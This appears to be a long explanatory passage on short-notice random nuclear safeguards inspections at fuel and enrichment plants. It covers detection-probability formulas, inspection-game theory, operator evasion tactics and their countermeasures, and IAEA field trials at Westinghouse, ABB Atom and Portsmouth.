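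Under the 14-visit plan, S has to be about 63% for the detection probability to reach 50%. The Los Alamos figures imply that a 1,000-tonne plant fills about 106 product cylinders a year, or one every 3.44 days, and that an operator would have to falsify two. V × F/365 is then 14/106, or 0.132. The bracket is (14 + 3.44 + 3)/3.44 + 1 = 6.9, which rounds down to 6. Multiplying the two gives 0.79, and 0.5/0.79 is about 63%. That agrees with Boyer and colleagues, who mostly needed values of S between 60% and 80%.

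If the cylinders are held for 32 days and inspectors visit 18 times, with everything else unchanged, the bracket rises to 12 and the formula gives a detection probability of 128%, which is impossible. The formula calculates the average number of successful visits, which can be more than one. This average works as a probability only when two successes are unlikely or impossible.

Gordon and Sanborn's way of choosing dates partly achieves this. Suppose the inspectorate lists 26 possible dates, two weeks apart, and picks 14 of them. A cylinder held for two weeks is on site for exactly one listed date, and the chance that the inspectorate picked that date is 14/26, or 54%. If the dates are chosen independently, the chance is 42%, because some visits fall in the same two weeks and find the same cylinders. The formula can still double-count when its window is long enough to include two listed dates.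 It is adequate for planning around a 50% goal, and Boyer and colleagues found that it gave similar results to Nishimura's. It also assumes that the plant fills or empties one cylinder at a time in each stratum, which they acknowledge is a simplification.

The four plans offer about the same protection, so the choice between them depends on how much inspection time each requires. The visit lengths in the table add up to 30 days on site a year for the 6-visit and 10-visit plans, 42 for the 14-visit plan and 36 for the 18-visit plan.

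In *A Scheme for Randomized Inspections*, Lu and Teichmann proposed a general way to reduce inspection effort. Suppose a diversion would be visible at only one of twelve monthly opportunities. Inspectors could attend all twelve and do enough work each time to have a 50% chance of spotting it, or attend eight chosen at random and do enough work to have a 75% chance. Both plans give a 50% chance overall, since 8/12 × 75% is 50%, but the second takes four fewer trips. Sanborn and Lu explain that the random schedule tends to need less effort because every inspection has an overhead. If that overhead were negligible, most of the advantage would disappear, apart from the value of surprise. In *A Model for Randomized Unannounced Inspections at Any Time*, Lu extended the approach to visits that can begin at any moment, and again estimated that the savings could be significant.

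### Uneven flows and short stays

All the calculations so far give every item in a stratum the same chance of selection. But real plants receive cylinders in batches, rush some orders and leave others in storage for weeks. In *Some Remarks Relating to Short Notice Random Inspection (SNRI)*, Murphey, Emeigh and Lessler (1991) examined how the conditions for a valid inference change when a plant runs differently from Gordon and Sanborn's. According to Sanborn and Lu, Murphey et al. warned that short residence times could undermine the calculated detection probability, and the field trials confirmed this.

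It doesn't take many short-stay items to do this. Suppose that at the plant with 1,000 assemblies and 14 visits, 200 assemblies leave after two days and the other 800 stay for 14 days. A two-day assembly has only a 7% chance of being on site during a visit. If all four false assemblies are in that group and the inspectors still check about a third of what they find, the chance of detection falls from 50% to about 9%. Even if the inspectors knew which assemblies would leave early and measured every one they found, the chance would be only about 26%, because they can't measure assemblies that aren't on site when they visit.

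Short stays also distort estimates of the total amount missing. Inspectors can estimate this total by averaging the differences between declared and measured values and multiplying by the number of items in the stratum. Suppose the operator has overstated each of the 200 short-stay assemblies by 0.5 kg of uranium-235, a total of 100 kg, and declared the other 800 accurately. Short-stay assemblies are a fifth of the year's output but only about 3.4% of those on site at any time. Inspectors using a simple average would therefore estimate a shortfall of around 17 kg, well below a significant quantity.

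Statisticians can correct for this by giving more weight to measurements of items that were less likely to be sampled. In this example, a short-stay assembly would count about seven times as much as a long-stay one. But inspectors would measure only about five short-stay assemblies in the year's roughly 140 checks, so one poor reading could change the result substantially. Weighting also can't account for items that leave before any possible inspection date.

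Planners therefore need to know how long items actually stay. Lu, Teichmann and Lu compared inspection strategies using residence-time data that Sanborn and Lu call very realistic. *Detection probabilities for random inspection in variable flow situations*, a 1994 Brookhaven conference paper, calculated achievable detection probabilities from realistic schedules of receipts and shipments. The approach is in routine use in Japan. In *Modification of Short Notice Random Inspection approach for LEU fuel handling facility*, Kumakura describes a sampling frame that covers inspection opportunities and the residence times of all flow items. This frame determines the number and timing of random inspections at the country's fuel plants.

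Simulation can also estimate the chance of detection when a plant is too irregular for a simple formula. A program can create thousands of imaginary diversions, apply the inspectors' plan to each, and count how often the plan detects them. *Stochastic Approaches for Calculating and Aggregating Detection Probabilities for Nuclear Material Diversion* describes one such program, which estimates the detection probability in each stratum for diversions of up to two significant quantities. Its inputs include the number of measurements inspectors made and their instruments' typical errors. Inspectors can use the result to find out how likely a past year's work was to detect a diversion.

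### Production that never reaches the mailbox

Sampling declared cylinders does not detect undeclared production at an enrichment plant. The operator can bring in undeclared natural uranium, enrich it in the declared cascades and take the product away, perhaps to enrich it further at a secret site. If the operator records none of this material, the declared receipts, shipments and stocks can still balance. Boyer and colleagues write that the Hexapartite project did not consider undeclared feed, and that the IAEA took up the timely detection of such production in earnest only in April 2005.

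They proposed using the mailbox to expose undeclared production. As in the Portsmouth dilution trial, the operator would record in the mailbox when workers connected or disconnected each cylinder, and inspectors would compare these records with the cylinders at the stations. A cylinder attached to the process but missing from the records would be evidence of undeclared production. Without the records, an inspector could not easily tell it from the declared cylinders.

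The holding time doesn't help in this case, since nobody expects an operator to keep an undeclared cylinder available for inspection. The chance of detection depends on how long the illicit work takes. Boyer and colleagues assumed that the operator of their 1,000-tonne plant had understated its capacity by 20% and used the hidden part to make low-enriched uranium. The hidden part would produce 4.08 kg of uranium-235 a day, so making 75 kg would take 18.4 days, which they rounded up to 19. They also assumed that the operator would stop during the 14-day annual inventory, when it knows inspectors will be present, leaving 351 days on which it might cheat.

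If T is the number of days with undeclared cylinders attached, T0 the number of days available and r the number of random visits, the chance of detection is:

P = 1 − (1 − T/T0)^r

One visit misses the activity with probability 1 − 19/351, or 0.946. Thirteen visits all miss it with probability 0.946^13, or about 0.485, so the chance of detection is 51.5%. With twelve visits it is 48.7%, which is why Boyer and colleagues called for at least thirteen.

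The number of visits needed depends heavily on the assumption that the operator diverts 20% of capacity. An operator who diverted 10% would need about 37 days to finish, and seven visits would be enough. At 40%, the operator could finish in ten days, and 24 visits would be needed. Boyer and colleagues thought it unlikely that an operator would devote the whole plant to undeclared production, and they are probably right, because customers would notice. But their thirteen visits would be too few if the operator diverted much more than 20%.

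The formula also assumes that inspectors will see any undeclared cylinder that was attached when they reached the gate. If, half the time, the operator managed to remove the cylinder before inspectors entered the area, thirteen visits would give only a 30% chance of detection.

This is why Boyer and colleagues added cameras to the scheme. The IAEA could switch them on for an inspection, or it could run them continuously and compare the number of cylinders in the pictures with each day's declarations. Continuous recording would catch some things that random visits might miss, such as odd maintenance work around the stations by someone trying to feed or withdraw uranium in an unusual way.

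### The inspection effort

According to Boyer and colleagues, the IAEA in 2006 was making one annual inventory check, eleven interim inspections and 6 to 10 separate unannounced visits to the cascade halls at a centrifuge plant. They put the total at up to 17 to 21 trips a year, none of which could detect undeclared production of low-enriched uranium. They proposed replacing the monthly interim inspections with 14 random ones, during which inspectors could also visit the cascade halls. With the annual inventory check, that would make 15 trips a year.

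The proposal involves fewer trips but may not save work. Each random inspection would last about three days, and both the Gordon–Sanborn and the Nishimura calculations require more non-destructive measurements than the existing regime. The number of laboratory samples, which cost more and take longer to analyse, would stay about the same. Boyer and colleagues claimed only that the effort would be equivalent or not much greater, in return for detecting more kinds of diversion. They also expected the shorter holding time, 14 days instead of a nominal 30, to eliminate some extra visits, since the IAEA had sometimes made special visits so that an operator could ship its product on schedule. All these figures come from the scheme's advocates and describe a design on paper.

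The design suits a plant of 1,000 tonnes better than a much larger one. A 9,000-tonne plant with the same hidden 20% could produce 75 kg of uranium-235 in about two days, and the formula would require around 120 random visits a year. At that rate, the IAEA might as well station inspectors there permanently. Boyer, Erpenbeck and colleagues similarly judged unannounced inspections for highly enriched uranium workable only if an operator needed about 20 to 30 days to make a significant quantity, which is likely only in small plants. Walker and Goldston (2017), in *Timely Verification at Large-Scale Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants*, simulated several kinds of misuse and also found that timely detection is difficult at large modern plants.

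The Los Alamos team proposed installing instruments that weigh and measure every cylinder without an inspector present. Inspectors would still come unannounced, 4 to 7 times a year, to take samples and check the equipment for tampering. Cylinders could then escape measurement because an instrument broke, rather than because inspectors missed a day. If the system sent its data weekly and failed once in a year, 96 cylinders could pass through a 9,000-tonne plant unmeasured.

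Inspectors could offset some of that risk by combining the instruments with random sampling. *Combining Inspection and Unattended Monitoring* (Jarman and Smith, 2016) shows that the two detection probabilities are fairly easy to combine. If monitoring has a 40% chance of revealing a loss and sampling has an independent 30% chance, the chance that both miss it is 0.6 × 0.7, or 42%, so the combined chance of detection is 58%. This calculation would overstate the chance of detection if the operator could defeat both in the same way, for instance by tampering with a scale used for both.

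## How an operator might cheat and how inspectors choose their dates

An operator that wanted to cheat would choose when to make false declarations, since it knows roughly how many visits to expect, sees the inspectors come and go, and can wait. The detection formulas mostly assume that false declarations occur at random through the year.

Mathematicians call this kind of contest an inspection game. According to *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013), the early work was on arms-control treaties. Dresher and Kuhn studied how an inspector should spread a few inspections over a larger number of periods when the other side can count the visits.

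In this game, an inspector with a limited number of visits chooses their dates, and an operator chooses when to start diverting material or decides to stay honest. The operator gains and loses nothing if it stays honest, gains d if it diverts material successfully, and loses b if the inspector catches it in time. The inspector's best outcome is no diversion, and its worst is a diversion it misses.

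An inspection can produce a false alarm at an honest plant or a missed detection at a dishonest one. The simplest starting point is an inspection that makes neither error.

### One visit and three possible dates

*Unannounced Interim Inspections* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2010), a study for the European Commission, starts with a store for spent reactor fuel. Inspectors take a full inventory at the end of each year and can make one more visit, at the end of March, June or September. In one version of the game, the operator wins if its diversion of fuel goes undetected for more than three months, roughly the time needed to turn spent fuel into a weapon.

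If the operator knows that the visit will be in June, it can start cheating in January, because the inspectors will arrive three months too late, or in July, just after they have left. No penalty, however large, will deter an operator that has no risk of incurring it.

Now suppose the inspectors choose among the three dates at random, with equal chances. If the operator starts cheating in January, only a March visit will catch it in time. If it starts in April, only a June visit will, and if it starts in July, only a September visit will. The year-end inventory will catch an October start in time. The operator therefore no longer has a safe period, because it faces at least a one-in-three chance of timely detection whenever it starts.

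The operator's expected gain from cheating is now (2/3)d − (1/3)b, so the operator expects to lose by cheating if b is more than twice d. More generally, if P is the chance of detection, the penalty has to be more than (1 − P)/P times the gain to deter cheating. At a 50% chance of detection, the penalty has to be larger than the gain, and at 20% it has to be more than four times the gain.

These ratios are easy to calculate but hard to use, because nobody knows how much a government values a bomb or fears exposure. Avenhaus and Krieger acknowledge that practitioners have not estimated either amount. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) notes that an identified violator can expect much tighter surveillance, so part of the penalty may be the loss of later opportunities to cheat.

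The same reasoning applies to inspectors who divide their work among several sites. Avenhaus, Canty and Krieger (2022) show in *Effort Bounded Inspections* that inspectors can deter cheating only if their total effort is enough to make it unprofitable at every site at once. Suppose one store holds 100 items and another 200, the theft of a single item matters, and the penalty is four times the gain. Inspectors must check a fifth of the items at each store, or 60 in all. If they can manage only 50 checks, theft will be profitable at one or more of the stores, however they divide the checks.

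### How long a diversion lasts

The three-month limit is rather artificial. Under it, detecting a diversion after fourteen weeks counts as no better than detecting it after a year. Avenhaus and Krieger also point out that governments may take weeks or months to react to a discovery. For most of their study they therefore use the expected time between the start of a diversion and its detection, which the operator tries to lengthen and the inspector tries to shorten.

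If the store's operator knows that the visit will be at the end of June, it can keep a diversion going for six months by starting in January or July. The inspectors do best by choosing March with probability 1/3, June with probability 1/2 and September with probability 1/6. For an operator that starts in January, the expected time to detection is then:

3 × 1/3 + 6 × 1/2 + 9 × 1/6 = 5.5 months

The expected time is the same whether the operator starts in April or July, so the operator gains nothing by choosing between them. But randomising the inspection dates shortens that time by only two weeks, a much smaller benefit than eliminating the safe period.

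Inspectors do better if they can come on any day of the year, because the expected time to detection falls to 12/e, or 4.4 months, where e is about 2.718. To choose a date, they draw a random number u between 0 and 1 and visit 12(1 − e^(−u)) months into the year. If u is 0.5, they arrive after 4.7 months. The formula never gives a date later than mid-August. An operator that started cheating after that would have less than 4.4 months before the annual inventory, so the inspectors can rely on the inventory to catch it.

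Avenhaus and Krieger apply the same methods to a fuel fabrication plant at Lingen in Germany, which was licensed to process up to 650 tonnes of uranium a year. Euratom inspectors visited it every six to eight weeks. Avenhaus and Krieger round this to two months, which gives five dates between annual inventories when IAEA inspectors could join the Euratom inspectors. Alternatively, the IAEA could come alone on any day.

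The table gives the expected time to detection in months, calculated from the study's formulas. The solutions for two visits on set dates come from Morton Canty's program. In the last two columns, each visit has a 50% chance of missing the diversion.

| Operator's planning and possible dates | One visit | Two visits | One visit, half missed | Two visits, half missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plans the year in advance; five set dates | 5.1 | 3.5 | 7.7 | 5.8 |
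| Plans the year in advance; any day | 4.4 | 2.6 | 7.3 | 5.2 |
| Decides again after each visit | 6.0 | 4.0 | 8.0 | 6.0 |

Adding a second visit shortens the time more than letting inspectors come on any day does. But poor inspections can cancel that advantage. In the bottom row, two visits that each miss half of all diversions give exactly the same time as one visit that misses none.

The inspectors can therefore choose between frequent visits and thorough ones. In a store with 100 sealed casks, they can cut the expected time to about 6.75 months by checking 78 seals on one visit or 39 on each of two. They check the same number of seals either way, so one long visit is cheaper if travel is the main expense and they can finish the work in the time they have.

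Detection is less conclusive at a fuel plant than at a store. A broken seal on a cask is strong evidence, and inspectors can check the contents immediately. At the Lingen fuel plant, they would find a discrepancy in the records or the equipment, but Avenhaus and Krieger write that inspectors could not conclude that uranium was missing until the plant closed its annual balance.

### An operator that waits and watches

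The bottom row of the table is the hardest case for the inspector. The operator decides in January whether to start cheating at once, and if it waits, it decides again after each visit instead of following a fixed plan.

With one visit a year, the operator's two sensible plans are to start cheating immediately or to start as soon as the inspectors leave. If the visit comes t months into the year and the inspectors miss nothing, the first plan lasts t months and the second lasts 12 − t months. The inspectors do best by coming after six months, which makes the two equal.

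If inspectors miss half of all diversions, they should visit earlier. The first plan then goes undetected for t months half the time and for the full year otherwise, an average of (t + 12)/2 months. This equals 12 − t when t is 4, so they should visit after four months, and the expected time to detection is eight months.

Randomising brings no benefit here, because any random plan with the right average date gives the same expected time to detection as a fixed date. The inspectorate could therefore announce its visits in advance. Avenhaus and Krieger recommend this model to inspectorates that want to be on the safe side, though they admit that this is a surprising conclusion for a study of unannounced inspections.

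This advice does not suit a plant with a mailbox. The model assumes that any visit after a diversion has begun can reveal it. That is reasonable for a broken seal, but a dummy assembly may leave the plant after a week. An operator that knew the inspection date could ship its last dummy before the inspectors came and start again after they left. Avenhaus and Krieger also leave out anything an operator might do to hide its activities after receiving notice. Elsewhere, Avenhaus has used inspections over time to illustrate how much the best strategy depends on the assumptions.

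When evidence disappears quickly, the inspectors' main problem is that the operator can keep count of their visits. In the store example, with one visit on a random date and a three-month limit, the operator stays honest until the inspectors have been. If they come in March or June, it can start diverting as soon as they leave and stay safe for more than three months. If they haven't come by the end of June, it knows they will come in September and doesn't divert that year. It can therefore divert safely in two years out of three, and once again no penalty will deter it.

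The remedy is to make the number of visits uncertain as well as the dates. The inspectors could roll a die before each of the three dates and go if it shows a one or a two. They would still make one visit a year on average, but the operator could learn nothing about June from a visit in March. The disadvantage is that the workload would be uneven, with no visit in about 30% of years and two or three in about 26%.

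Gordon and Sanborn's scheme for enrichment plants has this weakness in a mild form. If the inspectorate picks 14 of 26 possible dates and the operator knows the number, the operator is safe after the fourteenth visit. But on average that visit falls on about the 25th date, so little of the year is left to exploit.

Another way to keep the number uncertain is to divide a national total among many sites. Avenhaus and Krieger describe a rule for spent-fuel stores in the European Union that gave each store at least a 20% chance of a visit each year. By their count, four visits were enough for Germany's 16 stores. The manager of one store couldn't tell whether it would get a visit, or a second one. But safeguards are meant to check governments, and a government that watched all 16 stores would know after the fourth visit that no more were coming that year, so the national total would have to be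 uncertain too.

### Making the operator move first

Random inspection dates don't help much if the operator can wait for the inspectors to arrive before it writes its records. With a mailbox, the operator has to commit to any false record before it knows whether inspectors will check it. Without that commitment, the 50% chance of detection in the earlier example of a plant making 1,000 assemblies a year would be close to zero, however unpredictable the dates were.

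The mailbox doesn't stop an operator from waiting until the inspectors leave before it cheats. If they leave on Friday, the operator can start making false declarations on Monday, and only the possibility that they will return on Tuesday discourages it.

### Ways round the scheme

Most of the remaining ways to cheat are attempts to find out what the inspectors will do before committing to a declaration.

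The simplest way to cheat is to file late. If a plant finishes a dummy assembly on Tuesday and files nothing until Friday, it has three days to see whether inspectors turn up. A strict deadline limits this, since inspectors can treat any assembly that is past the deadline and has no entry as a discrepancy, whatever it contains. The holding period should also start when the mailbox receives the entry, rather than when workers finish the item, so that filing late delays the shipment instead of shortening the time inspectors have to check the declared item.

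An operator that has filed a false entry may try to "correct" it when the inspectors appear. Inspectors should therefore test the declarations as they stood before the operator learned of the visit. If the operator gets 24 hours' notice, the cut-off has to be the moment of notice, because the operator could use that day to change its entries. Later corrections can help explain a mismatch, but they can't replace the original declaration.

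The timing of corrections is also informative. If a plant files 60 corrections a year and the notice periods total 14 days, about two should fall in those periods by chance, and ten would be hard to explain as coincidence.

Items that leave early are harder to deal with, because the operator usually has a plausible excuse, such as an urgent order. Inspectors can count these items as unverified and draw a narrower conclusion about the year. If the customer's reactor is also under safeguards, they may be able to check the assemblies there. They could also require the operator to ask before shipping anything early, which would give them a chance to send someone.

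Travel arrangements can reveal a visit well before the inspectors reach the plant. A government that issues a new visa for every trip learns the approximate date in advance, and flight bookings or a request for an official escort may also reveal it. A long-term multiple-entry visa reveals much less. Inspectors who already work in the region need less preparation, and if they cover several plants, they can decide which one to visit after entering the country.

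Leaked inspection dates can reduce the chance of detection. Suppose 14 visits give a 50% chance of detection, but the operator learns of half of them early enough to have nothing false on site when inspectors arrive. Only the other seven visits can then detect cheating, and the chance of detection falls to about 29%.

The operator's last opportunity to cheat is at the gate, where it can delay inspectors by claiming that their escort is late or that they need a safety briefing. A time limit on access helps only if the inspectorate treats a breach as a finding in its own right.

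Avenhaus and Krieger report that the IAEA uses short-notice inspections in place of unannounced ones where cameras cover the time between the notice and the inspectors' arrival. On arrival, the inspectors review the recordings for undeclared activity. This method works better at a storage facility, where little should be moving, than at a fuel plant, where people handle uranium all day.

### Honest mistakes

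A serious objection to this scheme is that plants make mistakes, and an honest error can look exactly like a lie. If an honest plant gets 1% of its 1,000 entries wrong in a year and inspectors check 159 entries, they have about an 80% chance of finding at least one error. Treating every mismatch as a sign of diversion would therefore lead inspectors to accuse most honest plants, but they would catch nobody if they accepted every excuse.

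False alarms also weaken deterrence, because an operator that expects punishment even when it behaves well has less reason to behave well. With a 50% chance of detection and no false alarms, the penalty only has to be larger than the gain from cheating. If an honest operator has a 25% chance of suffering the same penalty, the penalty has to be more than twice the gain.

Avenhaus and Krieger leave false alarms out of their calculations. They argue that inspectors can clear up errors, such as a misplaced drum, on the spot, and that earlier studies found false alarms had little effect on the best inspection dates or the time to detection. *Imperfect inspection games over time* includes both false alarms and missed detections in a game with a single inspection.

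Inspectors can check a claim of clerical error by examining the item as well as its record. If someone mistyped a serial number, the assembly should still be in storage and contain the right amount of uranium. A typing error would not explain an assembly full of natural uranium. Inspectors can make this check only while the item is still there, which is another reason to seal it before asking questions.

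A shortfall of a few per cent in one assembly is harder to resolve because it may be measurement error. Over many assemblies, measurement errors should fall on both sides of the true value unless an instrument is badly calibrated. An operator hiding a diversion in its shipments has to overstate their contents, so its declared values will tend to be too high.

An operator could also deliberately file so many harmless mistakes that inspectors stop following them up. The inspectorate can agree on a tolerable error rate in advance and check more items when a plant exceeds it. Some honest but badly run plants would then face more inspection than they deserve, though they could reduce it by keeping better records.

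## What trials and routine use have shown

An inspectorate needs to know how many mistakes an honest plant makes before it can set a tolerable error rate. No formula can predict that, or whether a busy plant will leave finished fuel standing for a week. The IAEA tried random inspections at four working plants between the late 1980s and 1998. Three were in the United States, which already had nuclear weapons, so nobody expected a diversion there. The trials tested whether the procedures worked under ordinary conditions with a cooperative operator. The table draws on Sanborn and Lu for the first three plants and on Aronson and Gordon for the last.

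| Plant | Dates | Operator's declarations | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Electric, US | 1988 or 1989–90 | No mailbox | Inspectors could not cover all the flows |
| Westinghouse, US | 1993 | Daily, after the event | Some assemblies left early |
| ABB Atom, Sweden | 1995–96 | Weekly, in advance | Too few measurements |
| Portsmouth, US | 1997–98 | As each event happened | Typing errors |

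### General Electric's plant without a mailbox

General Electric's fuel plant was a sensible place to start because it handled large amounts of uranium and had an automated accounting system. (Sanborn and Lu date the trial to 1988 in one place and 1989–90 in another.) The IAEA drew up a random schedule of visits, and the plant was to hold material for a fixed residence time, so that in theory every item had some chance of being checked. Inspectors gave two hours' notice, which raised practical problems that the parties had to solve.

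The inspectors could not measure whole fuel assemblies, so they measured individual rods and followed them, as far as they could, while workers built them into assemblies. This is a weak substitute, because an inspector who loses track of a rod can't connect its measurement to a finished assembly. The inspectors also measured the uranium hexafluoride coming into the plant and the powder and pellets that the plant shipped out.

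The IAEA had been "unable to reach its goal to verify 100% of the flows", according to a report on the trial that Sanborn and Lu quote. It had not met all the conditions for random inspection, and Sanborn and Lu take the missing mailbox to be one of the gaps. General Electric's accounts may have been excellent, but without a mailbox the inspectors could not show that the plant would have reported the same figures if they had not come.

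### Prompt records and early departures at Westinghouse

The IAEA filled this gap at Westinghouse, where its inspectors made eight unannounced visits between March and August 1993, each lasting two or three days. Fishbone and colleagues write that everyone took great care not to reveal the dates. The trial covered only cylinders and finished assemblies, which made up by far the largest share of the transfers that the IAEA's criteria required inspectors to verify at a fuel plant. Over six months the mailbox recorded about 2,700 transactions, or roughly 20 per working day, involving about 1,000 assemblies.

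The plant filed promptly. For assemblies made after February, about 80% of the entries arrived one day after the event and about 15% arrived three days after, the normal delay over a weekend. Westinghouse never packed an assembly before declaring it, but in about ten cases, or 1%, it did both on the same day, which left inspectors practically no time to check the assembly against its entry.

The plant was less successful at keeping assemblies in place for the planned seven days, later reduced to four. Of the assemblies it packed during the trial, about 1.5% had stayed for one day, 20% for four days or fewer and 40% for seven days or fewer. These stays are measured from production, so the delay in filing declarations left inspectors even less time to compare an assembly with its declaration.

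Sanborn and Lu call the trial largely successful and treat the short stays as its one problem, affecting a small percentage of items. That is a fair description of ordinary production. But at a rate of 1.5%, 15 of 1,000 assemblies would have short stays, and an operator diverting one significant quantity might need to falsify only four assemblies and would naturally put the dummies among those 15.

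Planners can deal with this by basing their calculations on how long items actually stay at a plant, as Fishbone and colleagues suggest, or by asking for a holding time that the plant can meet. The IAEA's later norm of one to three working days would have suited Westinghouse much better, since about four assemblies in five stayed for more than four days. However, a shorter holding time requires inspectors to be available on many more dates.

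Inspectors checked few assemblies, at most about five per visit or 40 in all. If four of the 1,000 assemblies had been dummies, the chance of selecting at least one would have been 1 − 0.96^4, or about 15%. Even that figure is generous, because about three of the five checks were quick gamma-ray readings, which can reveal only gross defects. If the operator had instead removed half the uranium-235 from each of eight assemblies, and only the neutron collar could detect the loss, the chance of measuring at least one of them with the collar would have been about 12%, given about 16 collar measurements over the whole trial.

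Measuring more assemblies on each visit would have raised the chance of detection, but only about 24 were still within their planned holding time on an average visit. Measuring all 24 every time would have given the inspectors about a 57% chance. A 50% chance required 159 checks, or about 20 per visit. At their actual rate of five per visit, they would have needed 32 visits in six months to reach 50%, or more than one a week.

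The trial set out to test whether the procedures were feasible, so none of this counts against it. Fishbone and colleagues conclude that the surprise visits and the mailbox are both practical at a large fuel plant. However, they mention no exercise in which anyone planted a false assembly for the inspectors to find, and the Westinghouse trial is not evidence that eight visits are enough to verify six months of production.

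### Declaring a week ahead in Sweden

The Swedish trial, at the ABB Atom fuel plant, grew out of a discussion among the IAEA's safeguards advisers about reducing costs. They suggested that operators might declare more and open more of the plant to inspectors, and in return the IAEA could work more efficiently. Sanborn and Lu describe a scheme that differed from the American ones in almost every detail.

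ABB Atom filed its declarations weekly, each covering the week ahead. Inspectors could get into the process area within 30 minutes and could check nearly all the material in the plant, apart from scrap and waste. They mostly took small samples for laboratory analysis. For sampling, they grouped the uranium by "project", a fixed batch of material for one customer, rather than by type of item.

This largely solved the problem of finished fuel being available for inspection only briefly. Inspectors at Westinghouse had to check an assembly in the few days between completion and packing, but at ABB Atom they could check a customer's uranium at whatever stage it had reached, so the plant did not have to hold finished fuel for them. Declaring in advance also committed the operator to a forecast, and it would have had to explain any departure from it.

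Grouping by project created a different weakness. If inspectors chose to check one customer's batch, the operator could have covered a shortage in it with uranium from another batch, then moved the uranium back. Sanborn and Lu suspect that a better design could have avoided this weakness. The more basic problem was that the IAEA could not afford to take enough samples for an adequate chance of finding defects.

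The trial's own report nevertheless concluded that the approach was cost-effective, strengthened safeguards and had the operator's support. Sanborn and Lu call this conclusion very optimistic, which seems right. The scheme was cheap but couldn't afford enough measurements, so its cost-effectiveness should be judged by what a scheme with enough measurements would cost. The operator's support is easier to accept, since ABB Atom did not have to observe the holding period that Westinghouse found so difficult to keep.

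### Prompt entries or accurate ones

In 1996 the United States proposed that the IAEA verify the dilution of 13.2 tonnes of highly enriched uranium at Portsmouth. Only 3.7 tonnes were left by December 1997, when the two sides had agreed on the procedures and the experiment began. At an average enrichment of about 70%, the remaining material contained about 2.6 tonnes of uranium-235, or about a hundred significant quantities, so a 1% error in the total could have hidden one significant quantity.

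Inspectors could not confirm the dilution by measuring what came out. According to Aronson and Gordon, the plant fed between 1 and 80 kg of highly enriched uranium a day into a stream of about 39,000 kg of low-enriched uranium. This raised the enrichment of the larger stream by only about 1% of its previous value, and no instrument at the plant could measure that stream's flow directly. The IAEA therefore had to establish how much uranium left the cylinders and that it could go only into the larger stream.

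The IAEA visited once to check the plant's design and carried out two scheduled inspections and five random ones, with a final inspection after the last of the material had gone in. It concluded with a high degree of confidence that the plant had diluted all 3.7 tonnes of the material.

The random visits alone could not have justified that confidence. If the five visits were spread at random over the seven and a half months, a cylinder connected for 114 hours had only about a one-in-ten chance of being there when a visit began. The scales and cameras covered every cylinder for as long as it was connected. Inspectors had also sealed 30 closed valves along the pipework so that the gas could flow to only one place. The visits let them check that this equipment was sound, for example by examining the seals or by weighing a cylinder on a separate scale and comparing the figures.

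Inspectors had planned to measure the enrichment of the gas through the pipe walls near the blending point, but their detector could not withstand long periods clamped to pipes at 85°C. Instead, they sent samples of the low-enriched gas to a laboratory in Vienna, and the results agreed with the operator's declarations.

The mailbox computer ran without trouble, but the entries in it contained numerous errors. Aronson and Gordon attribute these to having the production supervisors on each shift make the entries, instead of the staff who normally kept the uranium accounts. The supervisors got the job because workers connected and disconnected cylinders day and night, and the IAEA wanted the mailbox to be up to date whenever its inspectors arrived. Aronson and Gordon write that the accounting staff would probably have avoided the errors but could not have filed the entries in time.

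With any mailbox, a slow declaration gives the operator time to find out whether inspectors are coming, but rushing it makes a mistake that looks like a lie more likely. The acceptable delay depends on how long the items stay. Most assemblies at Westinghouse stayed in storage for several days, so filing the next day left inspectors time to check them. A nearly empty cylinder at Portsmouth could come and go within 18 hours, before it would have appeared in a daily file.

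The arrangement at Portsmouth eased the difficulty by having the operator report twice. Supervisors reported each event as it happened, and every month the operator officially declared how much uranium it had diluted, cylinder by cylinder. The IAEA compared the two. The operator could prepare the monthly figures more carefully because nobody was waiting for them, but alone they would have been much weaker evidence, because the operator wrote them after learning which cylinders the inspectors had seen.

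Staff at the plant and at Brookhaven helped investigate the discrepancies, and the operator's logs were good enough to resolve all but one, which concerned a single cylinder. One cylinder can matter, because a large one can hold about one significant quantity of uranium-235. In this case the inspectors also had the weights and pictures, which supported the mailbox data as a whole. An unexplained cylinder would be more serious at a plant where inspectors had little evidence beyond the mailbox declarations.

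The other gap in the record came at the end, when the computer supervisors used to prepare their entries broke down and the operator could not declare the last two cylinders. The daily fax, which had worked well as a second route at Westinghouse, was not available here.

### From trials to ordinary practice

The IAEA had accepted random inspection in principle before most of these trials took place. In 1990 the conference that periodically reviews the Non-Proliferation Treaty invited the IAEA to study the idea. According to Sanborn and Lu, the IAEA's safeguards criteria for 1991–95 then endorsed random inspections at fuel plants to verify flows and rule out "borrowing", in which a state covers a shortage at one plant with uranium from another while inspectors are counting. A state can easily arrange this if it knows the inspection date, but it is much harder if inspectors may also visit the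 lending plant that week.

Some of the experts the IAEA consulted in 1991 were more hesitant. They accepted the statistics but worried about keeping inspection plans confidential and about inspectors' morale. They also asked how the IAEA could report on its goals for a plant that was not drawn for inspection. They had mostly been asked about a lottery between plants, in which some might go unvisited, so the last objection is weaker where every plant gets some visits and only the dates are random.

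The Additional Protocol, which came out of a reform programme the IAEA began in 1993, also widened inspectors' legal powers. Inspectors who are already at a site for certain other purposes can ask to see any place on it at two hours' notice. By the late 1990s, Sanborn and Lu thought that the legitimacy of random inspection was no longer disputed and that the remaining question was whether it suited a particular plant.

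The IAEA's 2017 design guide describes short-notice random inspections as typical for verifying the uranium that arrives at plants making natural or low-enriched fuel. It also lists mailbox declarations among the features that make a plant easier to safeguard. Scheduled visits have not disappeared, because inspectors often verify material flows in general at either periodic interim inspections or random ones, according to the guide.

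The number of inspections also depends on the type of fuel. Plants that use only natural uranium are likely to have fewer. If a plant mixes plutonium into its fuel, the IAEA may check its stock every month, although under some conditions it may replace these checks with random ones several times a year.

The guide uses the word "typical" without naming countries or giving numbers of visits, and practice has varied. Japan has the best-documented routine scheme, which Kumakura describes and which is built around residence times. At Lingen in Germany, the IAEA could join Euratom's regular inspections instead of inspecting alone. In its zone trial, Canada used unannounced inspections as a stopgap when plants could not take inventory at the same time.

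The IAEA keeps its approaches to individual countries internal, so an outsider can't tell how many surprise visits a given plant receives in 2026. The guide's description is now nine years old.

### Savings and the operator's side

The mailbox costs little. According to Aronson and Gordon, the IAEA asked for the Westinghouse software to be adapted for Portsmouth and estimated the cost at $65,000, including three months of one person's time. Inspectors' time is the larger expense, and advocates of random inspection expect to reduce it.

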